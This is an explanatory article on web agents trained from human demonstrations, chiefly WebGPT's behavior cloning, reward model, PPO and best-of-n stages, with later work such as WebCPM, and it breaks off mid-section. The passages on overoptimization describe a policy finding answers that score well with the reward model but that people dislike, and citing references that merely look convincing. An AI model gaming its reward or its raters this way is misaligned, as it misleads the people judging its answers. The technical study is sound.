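# Web-navigation agents trained on human demonstrations: WebGPT and its successors

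## What does it mean to train a web agent on human demonstrations?

A web agent is a language model that uses a web browser to carry out tasks given in ordinary words. It reads the open page, chooses an action such as searching, clicking or typing, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until the task is done. Some web agents work from written instructions alone. Others learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing tasks in a browser, stored as the sequence of pages each person saw and the actions they took. An early example is WebGPT, a question-answering system from OpenAI that learned from about 6,000 demonstrations and from human judgments of its answers (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). Collections have grown since then, and *WebChain* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) released 31,725 human sessions from 428 websites.

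In imitation learning, a model learns to act as a demonstrator did, without a score for success or failure. Almost all the work on web agents uses the simplest form, behavior cloning, in which the model is given the task and the page at each step of a recording and learns to predict what the person did next.

### The agent loop

Suppose the task is to find the Sunday hours of a bookshop called Harbour Books. The agent's first observation is the task plus an empty search page, and its first action is to search for the shop's name and "Sunday hours". The browser runs the search and returns a list of results, which is the second observation. The agent then clicks the link to the shop's site. The third observation is the page that lists the hours, and the agent's last action is to stop and report "11 am to 4 pm".

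A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action, and in a web agent the policy is the language model. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program extracts the command from that text, executes it in the browser and prepares the next observation. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) calls this program the harness.

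Stopping is itself an action, and an agent has to learn when to take it. Developers also cap the number of steps. In *UI-Mate* (2026), an agent for general computer use, an attempt ends when the agent issues a terminal action or reaches its step limit.

The agent sees only what the browser renders, not what the shop's server stores. It may not see all of its own past either, because pages are long and a model can take in only so much text at once. Ishmam and Marino keep only the latest page and everything the model has written at earlier steps. WebGPT started each step afresh with a short written summary. If the agent needs a price from a page it left five steps ago, the system must have been designed to keep that price.

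### What the agent observes, and what it can do

Three kinds of observation are in common use, and the choice largely fixes which actions are possible.

Simplified text is the oldest of the three in this line of work. WebGPT received the words of a page with the links numbered and the layout removed, and answered with commands to search, follow a numbered link, scroll, find or quote a passage, go back, or finish. It could look up opening hours this way but couldn't reserve a book, because it had no commands for filling in a form or pressing a button.

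Structured page descriptions remove that limit. The DOM (document object model) is the browser's tree of every element on a page. The accessibility tree is a simpler version, made for screen readers, that lists elements by role and name, such as a link called "Opening hours" or a text box called "Email". Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, describe a widely used toolkit that gives each element a unique number, so that an agent can write `click("47")` to identify exactly which element to click. The action list in *SynWeaver* (2026) is typical, with thirteen entries that include clicking a numbered element, typing text into one, scrolling, switching tabs, going back and stopping.

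These trees can be too large for a model to read. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that an accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a raw DOM can exceed 1,000,000, while projects that fine-tuned open models often had room for about 8,000. Such projects need a way to choose which parts of the page to drop. The trees also omit how the page looks. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to click the "Google Search" button, which is in the page description but hidden on screen behind the auto-complete menu. The click fails, and the toolkit passes the error message to the agent with its next observation.

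A screenshot shows when a menu is covering a button. An agent that works from screenshots acts by position, with commands such as `mouse_click(62.50, 8.75)`, where the numbers are percentages of the window's width and height. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for building its agent this way. People use the web through the same visual interface, which makes the agent's behavior easier to interpret. Page code varies between sites and changes with minor updates. A screenshot is also more compact than an accessibility tree, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

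A model that works from screenshots must read small print from pixels and click in the right spot. Finding the exact element or screen position that an intended action refers to is called grounding, and it is a separate skill from knowing what to do next. For example, an agent may correctly decide to open the "Opening hours" link and then click just below it. If the agent can instead choose an element by number, a program converts the number into a location, which removes most of this difficulty. Some agents receive a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn over the clickable elements, a technique known as set-of-marks prompting.

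### From a recording to training examples

Recording tools usually store more than any one agent needs. For each step of a session, Fan and colleagues save the DOM before and after the action, the action and its coordinates, and the target element's outline and identifying details, such as its text. They also supply screenshots and accessibility trees. One recorded click can therefore become a training example for a text agent ("click element 47") or for a screenshot agent ("click at this point").

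The raw stream of mouse and keyboard events is much too fine-grained to train on. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people using websites and desktop programs on their own computers, and found that a typical task produced thousands of low-level events, such as single key presses and small mouse movements. Their program merges these into actions a model could sensibly predict. A run of key presses becomes one typed string, a burst of scrolling becomes one scroll with a total distance, and mouse movement is kept only as the lead-up to a click or drag.

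Each action then needs to be paired with an observation. Wang and colleagues use the last visually distinct frame from before the person began moving the pointer. In the frame just before the click, the pointer is already on the link, so a model could get the answer right by clicking wherever the pointer is, without learning anything about the page. They also add a final frame with an explicit "terminate" action, because a person who has finished just stops acting, which leaves no example of stopping in the recording.

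Each step of a demonstration becomes one training example. The input is the task, the earlier steps and the current observation, and the label is the person's next action. Fan and colleagues' 31,725 sessions average about ten steps each, so they yield 317,993 examples.

### The behavior cloning loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from the demonstrator. Write g for the task, oₜ for the observation at step t, aₜ for the action the person took there, and π for the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action. For a session of T steps the behavior cloning loss is

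L = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(aₜ | g, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual action, averaged over all steps. A model that gave every recorded action probability 1 would have a loss of zero. The calculation for the bookshop session follows, with probabilities invented for illustration.

| Step | What the model receives | Recorded action | Invented probability | −log |
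|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task and search page | Search for the shop's Sunday hours | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Task, first step, list of results | Click the shop's own site | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 3 | Task, first two steps, shop's page | Stop and report "11 am to 4 pm" | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The loss is (0.51 + 1.39 + 0.11) / 3, or about 0.67. Most of it comes from the second step, where the model gave a higher probability to some other result, perhaps a directory of local businesses. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, so the second step affects the adjustment most. If the three probabilities rose to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.95, the loss would fall to 0.21. The chance of reproducing the whole session, which is the product of the three, would rise from about 14% to 53%.

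An action is a string of tokens that the model predicts one at a time, so the log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Ishmam and Marino write the loss per token and average it over each response. Most recent agents write out their reasoning before acting, and because every token in the response has the same weight, the few that make up the click have only a small share of the total weight.

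Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give an even simpler version, which counts the share of steps where the policy's choice differs from the demonstrator's. They note that the logarithmic version is the one widely used in practice. Both versions measure only agreement with the recording. If the shop's page had two links to the same opening hours and the person clicked the upper one, a model that chose the lower one would be penalized as much as a model that chose to close the tab. Foster and colleagues don't assume that the demonstrator's policy is optimal, and the model is trained to reproduce a detour in the recording just as it would a direct route. The training data also contains only pages that a demonstrator reached, which becomes a problem when an agent's own mistakes take it somewhere else.

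### Why a language model needs demonstrations

A language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained on a very large body of text, can already read a page and write a sentence about it. But Nakano and colleagues found that such a model had not learned the format of valid commands for their browser, which ignored any other output and still counted it against the limit on actions. Demonstrations taught the model this format and gave it a sense of when people use each command. Training a pretrained model further on input-output examples is called supervised fine-tuning, and when the examples are demonstrations, it is the same as behavior cloning.

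That explanation is now dated, because models follow instructions well enough that a developer can describe the commands in the prompt, the text the model receives, without changing the model's weights. The toolkit of Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues generates such a description automatically. An agent built this way is only prompted. It has not been trained on browser sessions specifically for this purpose, although the model's maker may well have included some in its general training. A fine-tuned agent stores what it learned from demonstrations in its weights.

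How much a prompt can do depends heavily on the model. Ishmam and Marino tested a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, on a benchmark of websites styled after different eras of the internet. It completed 1.0% of tasks when only prompted, 9.7% after behavior cloning on actions alone, and 29.8% after cloning that also covered the written reasoning, plans and notes. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 completed 70.9% when only prompted. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.5, not people, so the figures do not measure the value of human recordings. They do suggest that a small model lacks much more than the command format, because cloning the actions alone should have fixed most of a format problem.

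Fine-tuning can also make up for a model's smaller size, up to a point. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on popular live websites, Gupta and colleagues report a success rate of 78.2% for their fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters. They list 65.1% for an agent that prompts GPT-4o with screenshots in which page elements are numbered, and 90.6% for the same kind of agent with GPT-5. Their training data combined human sessions with a larger number of full-length sessions generated by models and programs.

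The two approaches overlap somewhat, because a demonstration can also go into the prompt. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes a method for converting online tutorial videos into sequences of actions, for use either as fine-tuning data or as worked examples that the model reads during a task. Using them as worked examples raised success on a desktop benchmark by up to 3 percentage points. *UI-Mate* splits a demonstration of the same or a similar task into ordered subtasks, and its agent issues a special command to mark each one complete. A demonstration in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and it affects the model only while it remains there.

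### Rewards, and two kinds of web agent

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own attempts. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes a state, acts, and receives the next state and a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. For the bookshop task, the reward might be 1 for the correct hours and 0 for anything else, regardless of how the agent found them.

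Many results, such as a paragraph-long explanation, are harder to check than opening hours. For these, developers can use a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score how good an output is. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the standard form, in which the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

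In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes that fine-tuning a model to imitate examples works token by token toward one particular text, while training against human preferences works on whole responses. Preference training also includes information about which responses to avoid, which a set of good demonstrations does not contain.

Developers have applied these methods to two families of web agent. The first, which includes WebGPT, browses to answer questions in writing, with sources. The second operates websites by clicking, typing and submitting, to complete tasks such as booking a table, placing an order or sending a form. Nakano and colleagues treated browser control for tasks other than question answering as a separate line of research, which had relied on reinforcement learning. The two families have since become more similar. For example, the agent of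 Gupta and colleagues can both fill in a form and message its user with the answer to a question.

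## How was WebGPT trained to browse?

WebGPT answers open-ended questions, such as how to train crows to bring gifts, with a short text and numbered references to web pages. Nakano and colleagues built it from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, in sizes of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They first trained GPT-3 to copy people who were using a purpose-built text browser. They then asked people to compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model on those judgments. They used the reward model's scores to improve the browsing model's answers, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which means producing several attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one.

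### The text browser

At each step, the model receives a block of plain text with labeled parts: the question, the passages quoted so far, a list of past actions, the title of the current page, the scroll position, the visible part of the page, and the number of actions left. The last line is "Next action", and the model completes it. Nakano and colleagues print a sample of this text for a question about crows. In the sample, the model has run a search, opened a page about gifts from crows, quoted a sentence and gone back to the results, so it has 96 of its 100 actions left.

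The browser executes the command and produces a new block, which is the model's only input at the next step. The list of past actions shows that the model opened the page about crows, but the model retains only the sentence it quoted from that page.

The model can issue these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click, with a link number | Opens the link |
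| Find in page, with some text | Jumps to the next place where the text appears |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
| Scroll down or up, by 1, 2 or 3 | Moves the visible part of the page |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and moves on to the answer |
| End: Nonsense, or End: Controversial | Stops without answering |

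The team used Bing to find documents because search engines already did this well and covered recent pages. They could then focus on training the model to use a search engine, which people do well and can demonstrate. When the model opens a link, a program reduces the page to its main text, numbers the links, replaces images with their written descriptions and extracts text from PDFs.

The model can quote only passages that are on the current page, so it can't invent a quotation, though it can still misread a real one. To save tokens, it can give just the start and end of a passage. The program ignores differences in capitals and spacing when it looks for the passage on the page.

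Browsing ends when the model issues an End command, runs out of actions or reaches a limit on the total length of its references. If it has at least one reference, it then enters an answering phase, where it receives only the question and the numbered quotations, each with its page title and domain, and writes the answer. It can no longer see text it read but did not quote, though it can still use what GPT-3 had already learned in training.

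Most of the questions came from Reddit, where other users had already answered them, so the model might have learned to find and copy those answers. To prevent this, the team removed search results and links to Reddit and to Quora, another question-and-answer site. The browser also blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question, or with the reference answer if there was one, and showed an error message. It did not block pages that covered the same subject in different words.

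Nobody can now run WebGPT's browsing environment exactly as it was, because it relied on the Bing Search API, which Microsoft scheduled to shut down on August 11, 2025 (*Bing Search API retirement*).

### Recording people at work

Of the 6,209 demonstrations, 5,711 answered questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The other 498 covered trivia, school science, fact-checking and questions from people trying out the system. Browsing and writing an answer took about 15 minutes per demonstration on average, or roughly 1,550 hours in total. Judging answers took about 10 minutes for each of the 21,548 comparisons, or roughly 3,590 hours, more than twice as long.

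Fifty-six contractors did this work, 10 hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 46 through the data-labeling company Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. They went through a paid trial of a few hours, and OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than by the task. Five of them supplied about half of all the data, which would have taken each about 500 hours if their tasks were of average length. Their habits and standards must therefore have had a large influence on the model.

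Contractors used a graphical interface with buttons and a readable page, while the model received blocks of text. The team designed the interface so that contractors and the model had essentially the same information and actions. This matters for behavior cloning because if a person clicks a link because of something missing from the model's text, such as a photograph, the model learns to click without learning why.

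There were two exceptions. The model received a list of its past actions, which people did not need because they could remember theirs. The model could also scroll two or three steps with one command, while people scrolled one step at a time. After a session, a program merged a person's repeated scrolls into these longer commands, so the model needed fewer actions.

In *WebCPM*, Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) object to merging consecutive scrolls. They rebuilt the approach for Chinese questions, in part because OpenAI had not released WebGPT's interface, demonstrations or trained models, though it did release 19,578 of the comparisons. They argue that someone who scrolls three times has looked at each screen and found nothing useful. After merging, the model never sees the screens in between and must decide from the first one how far to scroll. In one of their own recordings, about crop circles,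 the annotator scrolled down four times, went back up three times and only then quoted a passage, presumably after noticing something on the way. A model that saw only the top of the page could not work out that this was the right route. They present this as a likely difficulty for behavior cloning but do not measure it, and their own interface keeps every scroll separate.

In their data, an average question took 22.9 actions, including 2.5 searches and 3.3 page visits. At the same rate, WebGPT's demonstrations would contain about 140,000 actions before merging.

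In *WebGLM*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) considered this kind of data collection too expensive for practical use and replaced each part with something cheaper. Their system sends the question to a search engine once, and a small model picks out the relevant paragraphs. A language model wrote the 45,000 training answers, and they trained the model that scores answers on thumbs-up votes from question-and-answer forums. In their human evaluation, a version with 10 billion parameters did about as well as the largest WebGPT, so a model can reach that level on such questions without copying human browsing. However, Qin and colleagues found that their search model, trained on recorded sessions, did better than conventional retrieval without interaction. They had chosen questions that tended to need several rounds of searching, so the value of browsing demonstrations probably depends on how often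 the first search is not enough.

### Comparing answers

The cloning loss measures only how closely the model matches recorded human demonstrations. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that, for written text, such a loss does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. WebGPT follows the method of that earlier OpenAI project, which adds human comparisons of which output is better.

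Answers are hard to judge, though, if labelers have to find out whether they are true. Claims can be technical or vague, and two people who research the same claim may reach different conclusions. This is why WebGPT has to give references. Labelers did no research of their own and judged only whether each claim was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. According to OpenAI's announcement of the system, this makes the task more manageable and less ambiguous, and the reduced ambiguity means less random disagreement in the labels. However, a model can earn a good rating by choosing references that merely look convincing.

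For each comparison, a labeler read a question and an answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. The labeler then did the same for the other answer, compared the two on points such as coherence and unsupported information, and gave an overall rating on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Unsupported information was the most important criterion in the instructions, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question. For most of the project, the intermediate steps were required in only 10% of tasks.

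For training, the team used only the overall rating from these annotations, reduced to better, worse or equal. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

Labelers agreed with one another on the overall rating 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. These figures count a tie against a preference as half an agreement, so choosing randomly between the two answers would give 50%. Such rates seem normal for this kind of judgment. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Even a reward model that perfectly learned the typical labeler's preferences would fail to predict many individual ratings.

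### Step one: behavior cloning

The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations to predict the person's command from each block of text. The loss is the same as in the previous section, but with the written summary in place of the full history of earlier pages and actions. In the answering phase, the model learns to write an answer as the demonstrators did, given the question and the quotations.

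The WebGPT team set aside about 4% of the demonstrations to check for overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes its training examples and becomes worse at predicting new ones. Training normally stops when the loss on the held-out examples is lowest. But the reward model's scores usually continued to improve after that point, so the team used those scores to decide when to stop, which for the largest model was after three passes through the data. Because the reward model was trained on human comparisons, even the "cloned" WebGPT benefited a little from them.

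### Step two: the reward model

The reward model starts as a copy of the cloned model. The team removed the final layer, which predicts the next token, and trained the network to output a single number instead. Its input is a question and an answer with references. It does not receive the searches or the pages visited, so browsing affects the score only through the references and answer it leads to.

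The scores work like Elo ratings in chess: by the formula in the previous section, the gap between two answers' scores gives the chance that a labeler prefers one to the other. A lead of two points, for example, means 88%. For each comparison the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if one point below. The team counted a tie as half a vote for each answer, so the loss on a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal.

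The team used about 16,000 comparisons for training and the remaining 5,500 for evaluation. The compared answers came from models of several sizes at various stages of the project, because the team had already collected many comparisons while tuning its methods and did not want to waste them. Behavior cloning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning each used a separate set of questions.

### Step three: reinforcement learning

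The cloned model then browses on its own to answer questions, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in an attempt more likely if it scored higher than a second network predicted. PPO makes many small updates and limits how much each round can change the model's probabilities.

A single score after dozens of actions gives little information about which ones helped. The team noticed that answering accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps, so after each full attempt they had the model write 15 more answers from the same references. This roughly halved the amount of data the model needed. They also randomly varied the limit on browsing actions between 20 and 100, and took 90% of the questions from ELI5 and 10% from a trivia dataset.

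The reward model is only an approximation of human judgment. A policy that optimizes hard against it can find answers that score well and that people don't like, a problem known as overoptimization. To limit this, WebGPT's training subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts away from the cloned model. In the form given by Stiennon and colleagues, the total reward for a question x and an output y is

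R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π_RL(y | x) / π_BC(y | x)]

Here π_RL is the policy in training, π_BC is the cloned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy and the cloned model give an output the same probability, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

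The average of that logarithm over the policy's own attempts is the KL divergence, the standard measure of drift, given here in nats. The team stopped training the largest model at about 12 nats per attempt, when a typical attempt was about 160,000 times as likely as under the cloned model. The change per token is small, because an attempt contains many tokens. In an attempt of 600 tokens, an average increase of 2% per token would be enough.

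The penalty was mild. With WebGPT's β = 0.02, 12 nats of drift lowered the reward by about 0.24 points, a gap at which labelers would prefer the higher-scoring answer 56% of the time. Early stopping probably did more to limit the drift, and the team writes that it partly replaced tuning the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supports this reading. In its experiments, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given amount of drift but did not measurably improve the "gold" score, which stood for true quality.

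Each round of PPO training took several hours. It ran 256 copies of the browser in parallel and collected 256 model outputs from each. The largest model went through 18 rounds, or about 1.2 million outputs, most of which were probably single browser commands.

### An alternative: best-of-n

Best-of-n uses the same reward model without changing any weights. The cloned model makes 4, 16 or 64 attempts at a question, with some randomness in its choices so that the attempts differ. The reward model scores the answers, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Each attempt includes its own browsing, so the system can follow many different searches and then choose between them.

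Choosing the best of several attempts also shifts the distribution of answers away from the cloned model's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the formula for the resulting KL divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table shows the result of applying it to the number of attempts Nakano and colleagues chose for each model size, compared with the drift at which they stopped reinforcement learning.

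| Model size | Attempts (n) | Drift from best-of-n | Drift from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 0.6 nats | 10.5 nats |
| 13 billion | 16 | 1.8 nats | 6.8 nats |
| 175 billion | 64 | 3.2 nats | about 12 nats |

Lambert also says that PPO generally moves a model much further than best-of-n does. Best-of-n can't go very far because its drift grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) calculates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 attempts to reach a drift of 10 nats. But the two columns do not measure how much the answers improved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning drifts further than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and also drifts further before overoptimization begins.

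The three WebGPT models in OpenAI's main evaluation used only behavior cloning and best-of-n, because reinforcement learning added little to best-of-n. This choice shifts computation from training to use. With 64 attempts of up to 100 browsing actions each, one question could take up to 6,400 actions. Liu and colleagues already considered WebGPT too slow for everyday use based on the 13-billion-parameter model, which they reported took about 31 seconds to respond to a 500-token prompt.

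## How good was WebGPT, and how much came from imitation?

Labelers preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. That model combined behavior cloning with best-of-64, and OpenAI's other comparisons imply that the cloned model alone would have lost to the demonstrators. These results date from 2021. Models are now far stronger, and developers train search agents largely by reinforcement learning, but the results are still informative because the team compared its training steps with one another.

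### Against the demonstrators and against Reddit

The first evaluation used ELI5 questions kept out of training. Labelers compared WebGPT's answers with ones demonstrators had written using the same browser. They followed the same detailed procedure as for the reward model's training data, and a tie counted as half a win for each side. The 56% figure is for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

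The second evaluation compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question. Reddit answers usually have no citations, so Nakano and colleagues removed the citations from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new labelers who had never seen the detailed instructions, because ordinary users might not share OpenAI's criteria. In much shorter instructions, they asked these labelers to judge which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful overall, and to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. WebGPT won 69% of these comparisons. An earlier system by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues had won 23% against Reddit answers, though it used much less computation.

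The team nevertheless considers the first evaluation more meaningful. Both answers in it came with references, so labelers could check their claims, and the detailed criteria make it clearer why an answer won. WebGPT and the demonstrators wrote in a similar style, whereas Reddit answers read differently and sometimes contained links that labelers were told not to open. People also post on ELI5 to get original, simplified explanations, which labelers weren't told to reward, and many questions there attract only a few low-effort replies.

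Later work gives another reason to discount the Reddit result. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields to compare highly voted Reddit answers with those of a later version of GPT-3 that did no browsing. The experts preferred the model's answers 61.8% of the time, so a model could evidently beat Reddit without looking anything up. The questions and judges differed from OpenAI's, so the gap between this figure and WebGPT's 69% does not measure the value of browsing.

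The 56% figure has weaknesses too. Xu and colleagues read 50 written justifications from WebGPT's labelers and 50 from their own experts. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the labelers 20 times. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' justifications and 6 of the labelers'. The labelers more often rewarded answers for being concise or specific. WebGPT may therefore have won some comparisons with answers that an expert would have found incomplete. The 56% also applies only to the best model. When Xu and colleagues pooled comparisons from three WebGPT set-ups and left out ties, the human answer won 61% of 637 pairs.

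### Questions unlike the training data

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 short questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. In that paper, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and people on 94%. WebGPT's best model gave true answers 75% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure matters because "I have no comment" counts as true, and GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions under one of the two prompts the team tried. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3.

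People graded WebGPT's answers, while GPT-3's were scored with an automated metric. The team also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence, which accidentally left about 3% of them empty. The empty answers counted as true but uninformative.

Some of WebGPT's errors came from bad sources. Asked whether a wish will succeed if you dream about it, the model replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suspect that it chose sources poorly because questions like this one differ from the ELI5 questions it trained on. They also asked the model questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, wording each in a skeptical, a neutral and a believing way. The believing versions seemed to draw more inaccurate answers, though the sample was too small to be sure.

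The team tested the cloned model without best-of-n on TriviaQA, a set of questions from trivia websites. WebGPT writes paragraphs and TriviaQA expects a few words, so they fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-3 on 256 questions to extract the short answer from WebGPT's output. They compared the results with those of GPT-3 fine-tuned in the same way without WebGPT's output, and with those of UnitedQA-E, a leading specialized system at the time.

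| System | All questions | Questions and answers not in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without browsing | 58.7% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3 with the cloned model's output | 69.5% | 52.4% |
| UnitedQA-E | 68.9% | 44.3% |

Browsing added about 11 percentage points overall and 13 on the unfamiliar questions. The cloned model saw only 143 trivia demonstrations, so most of its skill must have carried over from longer questions. The model could search the live web (with trivia sites blocked) and used far more computation than UnitedQA-E. Still, GPT-3 could not operate this browser before training, so imitation alone had taught it something useful.

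### What each training step added

Labelers preferred the best-of-64 model to the plain cloned model 68% of the time. They preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning to the cloned model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

Much of reinforcement learning's initial advantage disappeared when the team tuned two settings of the cloned model: the number of passes through the demonstrations and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Comparison with a poorly tuned clone exaggerates the benefit of any later training step.

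Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n won, although both methods used the same reward model:

- Best-of-n uses more computation per question, and having many attempts may help in itself.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more sites and judge what it found afterwards.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from cloned and best-of-n models, so its scores may have been more reliable for their answers than for those of a model changed by reinforcement learning.
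- Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, and best-of-n has almost none.

The WebGPT paper also suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike, which would give best-of-n less to choose from. This may be why combining the two methods helped so little.

The team did not report how often the cloned model beat the demonstrators, but the published figures allow an estimate. On the reward model's Elo-like scale, a win rate p corresponds to a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)) points. The best-of-64 model beat the demonstrators 56% of the time, a lead of 0.24 points, and beat the cloned model 68% of the time, a lead of 0.75 points. The cloned model is therefore 0.51 points below the demonstrators and should beat them about 37% of the time.

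| Model | Points relative to demonstrators | Win rate against demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | −0.51 | 37% (inferred) |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | −0.19 | 45% (inferred) |
| Cloning and best-of-64 | +0.24 | 56% (measured) |

The inferred figures assume that leads measured in separate comparisons can be added and subtracted, which is a strong form of transitivity. This could fail if, for example, labelers noticed different qualities when comparing two model answers than when comparing a model answer with a person's. Errors in the measured percentages also carry over. But the estimate fits OpenAI's explanation, in its announcement, that human feedback enabled the model to outperform its demonstrators.

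To measure the effect of more demonstrations, the team trained models on different fractions of the data and scored them with a separate reward model. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13 points. At that rate, closing the 0.75-point gap between the cloned model and best-of-64 would take 5.8 doublings, or about 56 times the data. That is some 350,000 demonstrations, which would take roughly 87,000 hours to collect at 15 minutes each. Collecting all the comparisons had taken about 3,600 hours.

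This second estimate assumes that the trend holds far beyond the observed data, and that a point of reward-model score corresponds to a point of human preference. The trend would more likely flatten as the clone came to resemble the demonstrators, and then even 350,000 demonstrations would not be enough. Other ways of improving the system also had modest effects. Doubling the model's size added about 0.09 points, and doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.8 percentage points more accurate.

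### Can a clone beat the people it copies?

A perfect copy of the demonstrators would win half of its comparisons with them, so Nakano and colleagues did not expect imitation alone to exceed 50%. They said it still might, if the model were "less noisy" than the people it learned from.

Suppose a results page has one good link and four poor ones, and 60% of demonstrators click the good link while 10% click each of the others. A clone that samples from the probabilities it learned also picks the good link 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely choice. At 0.8, the setting WebGPT used, the good link's share rises to about 70%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. The clone then almost always makes the choice most demonstrators made and avoids their scattered mistakes.

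Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. In their setting, a model that samples from the learned distribution unchanged cannot beat the best of its demonstrators, but at a low temperature it can. They tested this by training chess models to predict the moves in human games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the stronger players' moves. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which is consistent with the model avoiding occasional blunders.

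*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) says that a majority vote helps only when the demonstrators' errors are uncorrelated and the training data covers the situations the model faces. If 60% of demonstrators clicked the same poor link, a lower temperature would make the clone choose that link more often.

WebGPT's data met the first condition only partly. Five contractors supplied about half of it, all working from the same instructions. The cloned model had strong default assumptions. When the team asked it 64 times what a wedding looks like, 20 answers mentioned America and only 4 focused on another named culture. The team lists GPT-3's training text, search results, the contractors and the researchers themselves as possible causes. Lowering the temperature would probably strengthen such a default.

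The inferred 37% is well below the 50% a perfect copy would achieve. If the estimate is roughly right, WebGPT's clone lost more through imperfect copying than it gained by averaging out mistakes. More demonstrations could have narrowed that gap, even if they could not have matched best-of-64.

### WebCPM: keeping the browsing records

WebCPM, a Chinese project by Qin and colleagues, comes close to testing imitation directly, because it used recorded human browsing but no reward model or reinforcement learning. Its 23 annotators produced 5,500 answered questions, with 15,372 supporting passages and 125,954 recorded actions. They abandoned 26% of the questions for lack of useful information, and inspectors then rejected a quarter of the remaining sessions for faulty searches or inadequate evidence.

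The team made small changes to WebGPT's commands, dropping "find in page", which annotators seldom used, and adding a command to join two quotations when a passage ran across two screens. They also trained separate models to choose the next action, write search queries, extract passages and write the answer. Their best action model, with 10 billion parameters, predicted the annotator's next type of action about 60% of the time. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 53.4% when the team removed past actions from its input.

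Eight people compared the system's answers with the annotators' answers to 400 test questions. The team changed the source of the supporting passages but kept the same answer-writing model.

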